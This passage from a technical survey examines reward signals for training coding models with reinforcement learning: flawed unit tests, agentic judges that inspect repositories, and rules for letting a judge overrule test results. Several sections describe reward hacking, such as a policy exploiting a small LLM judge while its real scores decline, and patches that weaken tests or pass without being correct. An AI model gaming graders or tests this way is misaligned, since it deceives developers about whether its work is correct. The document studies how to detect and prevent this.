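The share of these doubtful passes stayed at about 15% throughout training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The policy apparently never found a trick that worked across tasks, like "Certainly" and "python" in the arithmetic experiments. However, training raised scores on held-out MBPP tasks by less than three points even with the extended tests, so there was little gain for the weak tests to reduce. A larger model trained for longer might also find more flaws in the tests to exploit.

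False acceptances can also slow training by making tasks look solved. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random tasks from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, with four rollouts per task. Rewards soon approached 1, so few groups of rollouts had any differences in reward to learn from. The model's average score on three coding benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7.

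Ye and colleagues then selected KodCode tasks that were harder and had more tests, which brought the average to 57.7. They describe this as still below the untrained model, but their table shows it slightly above. Finally, they improved the tests with Themis, which raised the average to 58.8. In Themis, a language model writes programs that generate test inputs within the problem's limits, and a known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. This last gain of 1.1 points is the clearest evidence that the tests themselves mattered. The earlier gain may partly reflect the removal of easy tasks, which push rewards towards 1 even when the grading is perfect.

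Plesner and colleagues replaced the test run with a language model judge that read the code and predicted, in a single call, which tests would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 it reached with real test runs. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the decline with the smaller judge is consistent with the policy exploiting its grader.

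In mathematics, rule-based checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because of its notation. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to re-examine only the rejected answers and correct these errors. Policies trained this way averaged 54.46 instead of 51.82, and each training step took only 6% longer. Overruling a failed test is the same kind of override, but establishing that a patch is correct takes far more work than recognising two forms of one number.

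For repository tasks, the closest evidence comes from *The Verification Horizon*, in which the Qwen team tested a filter for flawed tasks. Training with the filter improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of strict tests from that of vague instructions. The team also found that faulty tasks were much more common among those a model never solved. A task that yields only zeros may therefore be too hard for the policy, or its tests may be rejecting correct work, and it's impossible to tell which from the rewards alone.

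## How an agentic judge examines a codebase

When every rollout on a task earns 0, someone has to inspect the patches to find out whether the policy failed or the tests are faulty. A language model can do this, but what it can establish depends on whether it can look things up and run code or only read what it is given.

### The two kinds of judge

You and colleagues write a single-call judge as a function:

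ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work to judge, C is the context that comes with it, and ŷ is the verdict. On a coding task, x is the patch, and C might contain the issue text, a test log and instructions.

An agentic judge collects evidence over several steps. Its state s_t holds the original material plus whatever the judge has found by step t. At each step, it does the following:

- It chooses a check based on its current state: a_t ~ π(· | s_t).
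- It carries out the check and observes the result: o_t = Ω(a_t).
- It adds the result to its state: s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t).

The symbol ~ means that the judge samples its next check from a range of options, so two examinations of the same patch can involve different checks. The judge might search for a function's definition or run a single test, and the result can help it decide where to look next. After the last step, T, the judge turns its final state into a verdict, ŷ = g(s_T).

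The survey's definition of an agentic judge requires at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies a specific point, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check. A judge that always performs the same checks in the same order can qualify, and so can several models that debate a text without looking anything up, but taking a vote over five scores from one model doesn't. The judges relevant to overruling tests are those that use tools to inspect the project.

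### Where the idea comes from

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a paper from Meta and the Saudi university KAUST. They wanted to grade coding agents that build small machine-learning programs from written requests. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 of these tasks, with 365 requirements in total. One task asks for a script that hides text in images, and its requirements include saving the images at a certain resolution and producing some that contain the word "FUTURE".

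Three human experts spent about 58 hours judging the output of three coding agents, and any two experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. They then spent another 28.5 hours reaching a consensus, and the researchers scored the automated judges against it.

The first version of the agentic judge had eight modules, and the researchers kept the five that worked best together. These five mapped the project's files and their connections, located the files relevant to a requirement, read them, retrieved passages from long records of the agent's work, and decided whether the work met the requirement. The researchers dropped a memory of past judgments because one mistake tended to cause others, and a planning module because it was unstable. A code search module added little because the projects had only a few hundred lines. None of the eight modules ran the program.

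Zhuge and colleagues added the modules one at a time to see what each contributed to judging OpenHands, one of the three coding agents. With only the deciding module, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 65.0% of requirements. Agreement rose to 76.0% with the map of the project, 82.2% with file reading, and 90.4% with a way to locate the right files. Adding retrieval made no difference for this agent.

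A single-call judge agreed with the consensus on 60.4% of the requirements for OpenHands, or 70.8% when it also received a record of the agent's steps. Across all three agents, the agentic judge's agreement ranged from 84% to 92%, while individual experts' agreement ranged from 76% to 93%. The single-call judge did best on MetaGPT, with 84% agreement, but MetaGPT met so few requirements that a judge could do well by rejecting nearly everything.

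These figures are from 2024, and the programs were small and new. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) credits DevAI as the first use of an agentic judge on coding agents, but criticizes it for not assessing overall engineering quality. Judging a patch to an established project is a different problem, because the correctness of a few changed lines may depend on code in thousands of other files.

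### Examining one patch

In the task pylint-4551, OpenAI's example of a narrow test, a patch could correctly add type hints to pyreverse's diagrams but earn 0 because it lacks the `get_annotation` function that the tests import. An agentic judge reviewing this patch would receive the issue, the patch, the tests and a working copy of the project. It might then follow the steps below, which combine methods from several systems, though no single system uses all of them.

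The judge starts by restating the requirements as claims it can check. The main one is that the type appears in the diagram. The example in *Use Python type hints for UML generation* shows `a : String`, but Python's name for that type is `str`, so the judge has to decide whether `a : str` is acceptable. It probably is, since the user complained that the type was missing. The merged change also marks attributes as optional, but a correct patch doesn't have to, because the user didn't ask for that.

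*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives a model a similar rule for auditing grades. If a patch fixes the issue as described and would fail the tests only because they require a name, message or format that the issue doesn't specify, the model should call the patch correct and report the tests as overspecified.

Next, the judge locates the relevant code and the project's conventions. It finds where pyreverse collects a class's attributes and where it writes them into the diagram. It also searches the old code for `get_annotation`. If the function isn't there, the policy had no way to know the name. But if the old code defined it and the patch deleted it, the import error would be the patch's fault.

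*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that explores a repository by asking questions about it, without running its code. The judge first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. For each question, a sub-agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns a short answer with evidence. The judge then evaluates the policy's patch using the issue, the reference patch and these answers.

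The judge also has to read the code around the patch, because the same line can do different things in different files. Ugare and Chandra (2026) give an example from Django in *Agentic Code Reasoning*. One patch is meant to produce a two-digit year with `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. Python's built-in `format` function would make this work, and a judge that sees only the patch is likely to assume that the line calls it. But the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the line crashes. A search for `def format` reveals the problem. In the pylint case, the judge would similarly check that pyreverse calls the edited code for the attributes in the user's example.

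The judge then runs the failing tests to find out why they fail. Here the import error stops them before they start, so the judge can't tell from the failure how the patch handles type hints. The judge can delete the import and the tests that depend on it in a scratch copy, then run the rest. If one of those fails because an attribute isn't marked as optional, the test is checking something that wasn't requested in the issue. If a diagram that used to work now crashes, the patch is at fault.

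Since the existing tests don't settle the main question, the judge writes its own tests. One could run pyreverse on the user's example class and check that the type appears in the diagram. Others could cover a type hint without a default value, or a class with no type hints. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) keeps a newly written test only if it fails on the unpatched repository, which rules out tests that would pass whether or not the bug was fixed.

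This rule has limits. The original pylint tests also fail on the old code, but only because `get_annotation` doesn't exist there, so the judge needs to confirm that its own test fails because the type is missing from the diagram. The rule also doesn't apply to tests of behaviour that the patch should leave unchanged, which should pass both before and after it. A few passing tests don't prove the patch correct, so the judge should also look for counterexamples, as the tool-using judge in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) does.

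Running the program end to end can reveal faults that tests of individual functions miss. The judge can run pyreverse on a small project containing the example class and look for `a : str` in the resulting diagram file. It should read the file itself, not just an image of the diagram. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge that relied on screenshots agreed with human verdicts on 95 of 120 computer tasks, while hand-written checks of the programs' internal state agreed on 113. The screenshots often left out logs and intermediate files. This result also counts against using a judge where a developer can write a reliable check in advance.

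Finally, the judge gives a verdict and cites its evidence. For the pylint patch, it could cite the absence of `get_annotation` from both the issue and the old code, the import error, the line in the diagram file, and its own test, which failed before the patch and passed after it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) uses fixed rules, rather than the model's judgment, to determine when the collected evidence permits a verdict.

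A single-call judge given only the diff and the failure log could establish much less. It could see that the tests import `get_annotation` and that the diff doesn't define it, but it couldn't tell whether the issue mentioned the name, whether the old code contained the function, whether pyreverse ever reaches the edited lines, or what the diagram looks like. Adding the issue to its input would answer only the first question. A broken patch without `get_annotation` would produce the same import error, so the log can't help the judge tell it from a correct one.

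### Does exploring lead to better verdicts?

Ugare and Chandra tested how well judges could tell whether a patch passes a task's tests. They used 200 patches that a coding agent had written for SWE-bench Verified, half of which passed. All the judges saw the reference patch, and the exploring judges could also read the tests but not run them. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the test result.

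| What the judge could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and patches in one call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the full text of the modified files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explore the repository | 84.5% (21 steps) | 87.0% (20 steps) |
| Explore and fill in an evidence template | 91.5% (43 steps) | 93.0% (38 steps) |

Opus got one more patch wrong when it explored the codebase without the template than when it was simply given the modified files. The template helped more. It required the judge to state what each patch changes, trace how each test would run, and give a counterexample if the outcomes would differ. Without it, a judge might notice that a patch changes additional files and assume that no test depends on them.

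Every judge in this comparison that filled in the template also explored, so the table doesn't show how much exploration contributed to the final result. Ugare and Chandra made that comparison on a different task, finding the faulty lines behind 43 Java bugs. With five guesses, Opus found all the faulty lines in a single call for 55.6% of the bugs without a template and 63.9% with one. When it could explore, the figures were 60.5% and 72.1%. The samples are small, but they suggest that exploring helps more when the judge must write down what it finds.

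The remaining errors on the patches show why running the code matters. Opus sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, or guessed the behaviour of an outside library from its function names because the source wasn't available. In other cases, it noticed a real difference between two patches but wrongly concluded that the difference wouldn't affect the tests.

Zeng and colleagues varied how many questions their judge investigated. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one, where 50% is chance. On patches for SWE-bench Verified, the judge's AUC was 78.3% with no questions and 81.0% with four. It was slightly lower with six or eight questions than with four, perhaps because the extra answers were redundant or misleading.

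GPT-5.4, prompted to judge without special training for the task, scored 75.9%. Zeng and colleagues' judge scored higher even without asking any questions, so much of its lead probably comes from its training. Exploration still helped in some cases. In one, a policy fixed the colour of a label in matplotlib, a plotting library, by adding a short condition, whereas the reference patch restructured the code. A judge that read only a fixed prompt gave the policy's patch 0.035 out of 1. Zeng and colleagues' judge confirmed that the fix covered both axes of the plot and gave it 0.996.

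However, the matplotlib patch passed its tests. Both studies treat the test result as the right answer, so they would count a judge as wrong for correctly accepting the pylint patch. The studies show that judges that explore the codebase can recognise an unfamiliar solution, but not how often those judges are right when the tests are wrong.

### Writing a checklist once per task

Examining every patch separately repeats a lot of work, because all rollouts on a task start from the same repository. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) avoid this by having an agent explore the repository once and write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for scoring a solution. A second model then scores each patch in a single call. In the survey's notation, the agent writes part of the context C, and a single-call judge computes J(x,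 C).

The agent sees the issue and the old code, but not the hidden tests, the reference patch or any of the patches it will help to grade. Its criteria cover four areas: whether the edits are limited to what the fix needs, whether they meet the issue's requirements, whether the patch avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run as intended. Each criterion has a weight w_i from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The second model gives it a score s_i of 0 or 1, and the patch's overall score is the weighted average:

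S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose the best of several attempts at each task. Two policies each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5 scored the patches. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| How to choose among the 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
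|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Run tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Compare with an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Ask a single-call judge, without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Use the agent's rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Run the hidden tests (upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric did best for both policies, closing more than half the gap between random choice and the upper limit. Its scores also separated passing from failing patches well, with an AUC of 88.6% on Qwen3-32B's patches. This isn't directly comparable with Zeng and colleagues' 81.0% because the patches were different.

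To see what exploration contributed, the researchers had Sonnet write rubrics from the issue alone. The success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to slightly below the rate with no rubric. It fell by only 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder, less than the ±2.2-point margin the paper gives for the 54.2% figure. For Qwen3-Coder, most of the gain from adding a rubric therefore seems to come from having a checklist at all.

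Exploration made the criteria more specific. For an issue in SymPy's parser, which turns text into mathematical expressions, the rubric written from the issue alone called for a patch to the code that handles relational operators. The agent's rubric called for adding a `visit_Compare` method to the `EvaluateFalseTransformer` class. The agent's criterion is easier to check, but a correct fix elsewhere in the parser could fail it, much as it could fail a narrow test.

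Even the human-written reference patches averaged only 0.82 under Sonnet's rubrics, partly because some criteria were too strict about where to make a change. Raghavendra and colleagues also took a sample of 100 tasks and had GPT-5 examine cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because they identified a missed root cause or an unhandled case. The other 46% were of little use, for example because they were redundant, demanded unnecessary details or conflicted with the issue. These classifications come from one model, but they suggest that a low rubric score is weak grounds for overturning a pass.

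The agent writes its rubric before seeing any patch, so it also can't investigate anything unexpected in one. For example, it would have had little reason to check which `format` function the Django patch calls. The scoring model doesn't run anything either, so it has to judge whether the code would work by reading the patch.

### Why some comparisons show no benefit

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three non-agentic models that reason before they score. They used three benchmarks where a judge must pick the better of two answers, taking published scores where they existed and running the missing tests themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

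| Benchmark | TIR-Judge (agentic) | Other four agentic judges | Three non-agentic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 52.0–87.6 | 80.1–86.0 |
| RM-Bench | 83.7 | 50.2–66.9 | 70.4–73.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 44.8–51.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

TIR-Judge, which can run code, came first on two benchmarks, but the other agentic judges all did worse than the non-agentic models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. You et al. conclude that agentic judges are not always better than non-agentic ones.

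The comparison is a limited test of how much gathering evidence helps a judge. The benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers to questions about subjects such as chat, safety, mathematics and code. The judge can often decide from the text alone, so it has nothing useful to look up. The non-agentic models had also been trained for this kind of comparison, whereas some of the agentic judges were general-purpose models with added checking procedures. The differences in score therefore reflect training as well as the use of tools.

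Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *AJ-Bench* to isolate the effect of tools on a judge's accuracy. They collected 516 recorded attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks, which involved searching the web, changing files and databases, or using office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state of the system, so that a judge could inspect it. They ran the same model as a judge with and without tools and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted attempts that were correct with the share of correct attempts that the judge accepted.

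With tools, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but by less than 2 on database tasks. Tools didn't fully make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. None of the tasks involved judging patches to a codebase, but they resemble that problem more closely than preference benchmarks do, because a judge often can't see the result of the work in the text that describes it.

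### What an examination costs

The original agentic judge took 118 minutes to evaluate DevAI and cost $30.58 in model fees. The single-call judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because no module selected the relevant material for it. Zhuge and colleagues estimated that the human experts' 86.5 hours cost about $1,300, assuming a wage of $15 an hour, which is low for experts.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's time matters less if the rollouts are slow. Zeng and colleagues measured 7,680 rollouts, in which the policy took an average of 2,308 seconds to produce a patch. Their judge then took about 180 seconds, or 7.2% of the total. Running the sub-agents in parallel saves time, but not computation. A judge that chooses each check based on the previous result can't run its checks in parallel as easily, and You and colleagues warn that its delays add up.

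The number of steps also affects accuracy. In Ugare and Chandra's experiment, the evidence template roughly doubled the number of steps. Shi and colleagues found that allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more turns raised its scores, especially when the initial limit was low. More reasoning between turns raised scores less reliably. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high.

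Writing a rubric took an average of 22.9 model calls and cost $0.245 per task, and scoring each patch with it cost another $0.003. For 16 patches, the total is $0.293, compared with $0.515 for having an agent write tests and then running them. With eight rollouts per task, the rubric method would cost about $0.27. If a judge instead explored the repository separately for each of the eight patches, at $0.245 each, the total would be $1.96.

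Some developers save money by using a single model call and giving the judge better evidence. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants several bugs in machine-learning projects for an agent to repair, does this for its overall review of each repair. Separate calls for each bug would have been expensive across thousands of rollouts. The judge receives the code changes and measurements of how much each planted bug had affected the program's results. The developers could make these measurements because they planted the bugs themselves. For an ordinary GitHub issue, nobody knows in advance which measurements a judge will need.

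## When the judge may change the test result

The training program needs a rule for cases where the judge and the tests disagree about a patch. It could always follow the judge, but then the tests would matter only as evidence for the judge. It could also let the judge overrule only failures, or only passes. More cautious rules add the judge's score to the test result without replacing it, or accept an override only if the judge supplies executable evidence.

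### What each rule does to 1,000 rollouts

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 rollouts, 300 of them correct. The tests reject 25% of the correct rollouts and pass 2% of the incorrect ones. A judge accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 10% of incorrect ones, regardless of the test result. The table shows how many errors remain under each rule.

| What the judge may overrule | False rejections | False acceptances | All errors |
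|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tests alone) | 75 | 14 | 89 |
| Failures only | 7.5 | 82.6 | 90.1 |
| Passes only | 97.5 | 1.4 | 98.9 |
| Failures and passes | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Letting the judge overrule test failures removes nine-tenths of the false rejections but raises false acceptances almost sixfold. Letting it overrule passes removes nine-tenths of the false acceptances but adds 22.5 false rejections. The judge is right 90% of the time, but the tests are right 91% of the time, so every rule leaves more errors than the tests alone.

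To see when overruling failures helps, let q be the share of rejected rollouts that are actually correct. The judge accepts correct rollouts at rate s and incorrect ones at rate f. Out of N rejected rollouts, it restores qsN correct ones and wrongly rewards (1 − q)fN incorrect ones. The total number of errors falls only if

qs > (1 − q)f

In the example, the tests rejected 75 correct rollouts and 686 incorrect ones, so q is 75/761, or 9.9%. The judge restores the reward for about 68 of the correct rollouts and wrongly rewards about 69 of the incorrect ones. Solving the condition for q gives q > f/(s + f), which is 10% for this judge, so the example narrowly fails the condition.

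Lowering f matters more here than raising s. A judge that recognised every correct solution would restore only 7.5 more rollouts, whereas halving f would prevent 34 false rewards.

The same reasoning applies to passes. Only 14 of the 239 passing rollouts are wrong, so the judge rejects more correct rollouts (about 23) than wrong ones (about 13). Weaker tests would change this balance by letting more wrong patches pass. If 26.1% of passes were wrong, the rate Zhang and colleagues found, the same judge would catch 235 wrong patches per 1,000 passes and reject 74 correct ones.

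Rad and colleagues' model predicts that letting the judge overrule failures helps training slightly, even though the total number of errors goes up. The gap in average reward between correct and incorrect rollouts, 1 − α − β, rises from 0.73 with the tests alone to about 0.86 with the judge. After division by the standard deviation, the difference in advantage rises slightly, from 1.71 to 1.77.

But the share of rewarded rollouts that are correct falls from 94% to 78%, and random errors are an assumption of the model. In experiments, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections when the gap was the same. A developer should therefore want a judge that clears the break-even condition comfortably.

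### Tasks known to have narrow tests

The case for letting the judge overrule failures is stronger if the developer already knows that a task has narrow tests. Suppose the tests reject 75% of correct rollouts instead of 25%, and nothing else changes. The failures now include 225 correct rollouts, so q is about 25%. The judge restores about 203 of them and still wrongly rewards about 69 incorrect ones.

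Zhang and colleagues have data on how large q can be. Their audit flagged assertions, the lines in a test that check a result, that rejected reasonable fixes. For 20 flawed tasks that the base model sometimes solved, they could disable every flagged assertion. When they did so and reran the tests on rollouts that had earned 0 in training, 30% passed. If all of those were correct, the judge in the example would restore the reward for 270 of every 1,000 failed rollouts and wrongly reward 70 others. Some of the rollouts that passed were probably wrong, though, since the remaining tests can miss faults too.

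One example comes from pandas. The task is to warn users that the library will stop accepting JSON data passed directly as text. The issue doesn't give the wording of the warning, but the test requires the original programmer's exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning, and the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four others failed only that test.

With the tests alone, the two passing rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If a judge also passed the four working solutions that the tests failed, all six working solutions would get +0.58, and the two with other failures would get −1.73. The policy would then be rewarded for a working patch whether or not the patch repeats a sentence the policy never saw.

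These results suggest letting the judge override failures only on tasks that an audit has flagged. A simple audit might be enough. Without running anything, Claude Opus 5.5 alone matched Zhang and colleagues' final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol alone matched it on 95%. Nobody has tested whether such a simple audit is accurate enough to guide training.

### Rechecking failed answers in mathematics

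In mathematics, researchers have already tried overruling only failures during live training. They used TinyV, the small model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based grader. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how often the grader's rejections were wrong. They had two larger language models compare about 226,000 rejected answers with the answer key, and both models accepted 38.5% of them. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found that the models had wrongly accepted only one.

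With q at 38.5%, a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would correctly reward about 35 of every 100 rejected answers and wrongly reward about 6. Most of the grader's errors were on answers containing words, unusual formatting or different notation. Early in training, the grader marked every answer in the group wrong for about 50% of problems, compared with 35% according to the larger models. Correcting its errors therefore gave the policy more groups to learn from.

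TinyV's measured benefit was largest on answers that are hard to grade by rule. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a benchmark of 250 such answers rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. Its average across three standard benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose by only 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues scored the standard benchmarks with the rule-based grader, which may have hidden some improvement. They also chose training questions known to cause false rejections, so an ordinary set would probably show less benefit.

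TinyV's task is easier than judging code. It is given the correct answer and only has to check whether the policy's answer means the same thing. A coding judge may have the reference patch, but a correct patch can behave differently from it where the issue doesn't specify the behavior.

### Tasks the policy never solves

When all eight rollouts in a group fail, any learning signal comes from the judge. If all eight are incorrect, f is 0.1 and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false reward is

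1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

In 38% of groups, exactly one wrong solution would be rewarded, with an advantage of +2.65 after normalisation. Training would move the policy further towards it than towards either correct solution in a group where two had passed. To keep false rewards out of 95% of such groups, the developer would need a judge with a false-positive rate f of about 0.6%.

The independence assumption matters because if all eight patches contain the same mistake, the judge may accept all of them, and every advantage stays at zero. The worst case for training is a mistake that appears in only some patches and that the judge reliably accepts, because the policy would be rewarded for the same mistake each time.

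Refusing all overrides on unsolved tasks would avoid this danger, but the tests are most often wrong on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks their base model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On one moto task, the tests require a second function that isn't mentioned in the issue. During training, 30 of 40 rollouts made the change requested in the issue but received no reward, and the only rewarded rollout went beyond that request.

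A developer could lower f by requiring two judges to agree before overruling a failure. If their errors were independent, f would fall to 0.01 and s to 0.81. The chance of a false reward in a group of eight incorrect rollouts would drop to about 8%. In the example with 1,000 rollouts, the pair would restore about 61 and wrongly reward about 7. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. A second judge also adds to the cost.

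### Evidence for overturning a pass or a failure

The training program can confirm that a patch is wrong by running a single counterexample, without trusting the judge's reasoning. It has no equally short way to confirm that a patch is correct, since the patch may still fail on an input nobody has tried.

This is a good reason to let the judge overturn a pass only with a counterexample. Suppose the judge in the example finds counterexamples for half of the 14 wrong passes and never produces a bad one. Total errors then fall from 89 to 82, whereas letting the judge overrule passes on its opinion alone raised them to 99. The judge in *Beyond the Verdict* earns a bonus during its training for a valid counterexample that overturns an official acceptance.

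A counterexample is only as reliable as the judge's knowledge of the correct result. To avoid depending on that knowledge, Zhang and colleagues looked for inputs on which the original code and the reference patch behave the same but the policy's patch behaves differently. Such an input suggests that the policy's patch broke something. However, the method misses incomplete fixes, and 37.3% of the passing patches remained undetermined.

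Two of the researchers, who did not know the method's verdicts, then reviewed 15 patches that it had marked as wrong. One judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. Running the script shows that two programs behave differently, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is a fault.

Overturning more passes may also not improve the policy much. Zhang and colleagues turned their counterexamples into new tests for 143 of 512 training tasks. In a sample of passing patches from training, the new tests caught a quarter of the wrong ones. Rewards on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, but scores on held-out tasks did not change detectably. The held-out tasks still used their original tests, so these scores can't be used to tell whether the policy had learned to write fewer wrong patches that pass.

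When a patch fails a test, executable evidence can at least narrow what the judge has to decide. The judge could write a different fix that follows the issue and show that the same assertion rejects it too. The training program would then disable only that assertion and run all the other tests on the policy's patch. Those tests could still catch an unrelated fault that the judge might miss if it replaced the whole result.

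Zhang and colleagues did this only after training had finished, in the experiment where 30% of failed rollouts passed. Whether the alternative fix is reasonable is a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged assertions, and in 33 cases they agreed that neither the issue nor the code determined what the assertion required.

Disabling an assertion also works poorly when little else tests the requested behaviour. In the pylint task, the tests can't load without `get_annotation`. If the judge removes everything that depends on that function, passing the remaining tests proves little about the type hints in the diagram. The judge would have to write new tests, and those could be wrong too.

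*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for checks that a model writes. The system, built at Huawei, evaluates office work such as spreadsheets and reports. Each check returns a result and a receipt showing the evidence. For example, a receipt might show that a report gives a completion rate of 92% when the underlying data give 78%. The receipt also distinguishes a proven violation from missing evidence and from a check that failed to run.

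Before using the checks, the system tries them on labelled examples, including some near misses. It accepts a repair to a faulty check only if the repair fixes an error without causing a new one on these examples. It then freezes the checks while an agent uses them to revise its work. When choosing between versions of that work, the system rejects any version that fails a test that the agent's attempt without the checks passed.

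This raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on another. The gains came from revising and selecting outputs, not from training the agent. Feng and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a possible use but don't test it. They rely on language models to label the examples, so no repair would correct a consistent mistake in the labels.

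The distinction between a violation and missing evidence would also be useful in an override rule. A judge that can't run the code, or can't tell what the issue requires, could abstain and leave the test result in place. If it had to choose, it would sometimes guess wrong and assign a false reward.

### Adding a score to the test result

A developer can also give the judge some influence without letting it reverse a test result. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model to read the full record of a rollout and estimate the probability that it solved the issue. This model doesn't run code or explore the repository. Its score S, between 0 and 1, enters the reward as follows:

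- 1 + S if the patch passes the tests
- S if the patch fails
- −0.5 + S if the policy didn't finish

A failing patch can therefore never earn more than a passing one. The score only separates rollouts with the same test result, so it reduces the harm from a false rejection but doesn't fully correct it. For example, a group might contain two rollouts that pass with scores of 0.8, one correct rollout that fails with a score of 0.9, and five incorrect ones that fail with scores of 0.2. The tests alone would give the correct but rejected rollout an advantage of −0.58. Adding the scores raises its advantage to +0.31, compared with +1.63 for the two that passed. Fully overriding its test result would raise its advantage to +1.29.

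This protection disappears when every rollout fails. If seven failed patches score 0.10 and the eighth scores 0.12, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as if a judge had overruled its failure. A small scoring error can therefore have the same effect as a false override. Leaving out the division, as Song and colleagues do, would keep the advantage proportional to the difference in scores.

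Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the combined reward, and it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The same model trained on test results alone solved 51.8%, or 15 fewer tasks. The table shows results on other benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM score | 35.7% | 22.4% | 32.5% |
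| Tests alone | 33.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM score alone | 33.0% | 20.4% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated score alone | 21.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |

A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the patches that receive 0.9 are correct. In an early experiment, two scoring models were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Yet training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other, whose scores were less well calibrated and separated correct from incorrect patches less reliably. Picking the best attempt only requires a correct patch to get the top score, but during training every score affects the reward. Developers therefore can't rely on best-of-several results alone to choose a judge for training.

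SWE-RM was trained on rollouts labelled by fail-to-pass tests, including correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected. It may still score a correct patch highly when a narrow test rejects it, because most tests in its training data probably weren't narrow. But the 3-point gain doesn't show that it does this often, because the score also gives the policy more detailed feedback than a 0 or 1, and that alone could explain the gain.

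*ExecCritic* (2026) similarly limits the reward for weaker evidence. It trains an agent to repair code using feedback from a selected test. A repair that passes that test but fails the official evaluation earns only part of the reward.

### What laboratories have disclosed

No published training run appears to have let an agentic judge overrule individual test results on repository tasks. TinyV overrules failures during training, but it works on mathematics and uses a single model call. SWE-RM influences the reward during training, but it can't score a failing patch above a passing one and doesn't gather evidence. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge altogether. Laboratories may do more than they publish, but their public accounts contain too little detail to tell.

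Cognition comes closest with SWE-1.5, a coding model it released in October 2025. TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second* reports that the training combined classical tests, rubrics and agentic grading. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) says the aim was to teach the model to write clean, maintainable code as well as code that passes tests. Neither account explains what happened when the graders disagreed, and a judge that rewards clean code can work alongside the tests without overruling them.

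Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, describe how Cognition scaled up reinforcement learning for the next model. They cover computing speed and side effects such as overthinking and excessive self-verification, but not how they graded the rollouts.

Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with different graders for different tasks, according to *Beyond Vibe Coding* (2026), an article based on the technical reports for that model and Zhipu's GLM-5. For software issues, Microsoft used only unit tests, after filtering 4.87 million pull requests down to 265,000 usable problems. For tasks that involve choosing and using tools, it combined a grading script, a language model judge and a model trained on human preferences. Zhipu built an agentic judge for websites, which opens each page in a browser and tests how it looks and responds.

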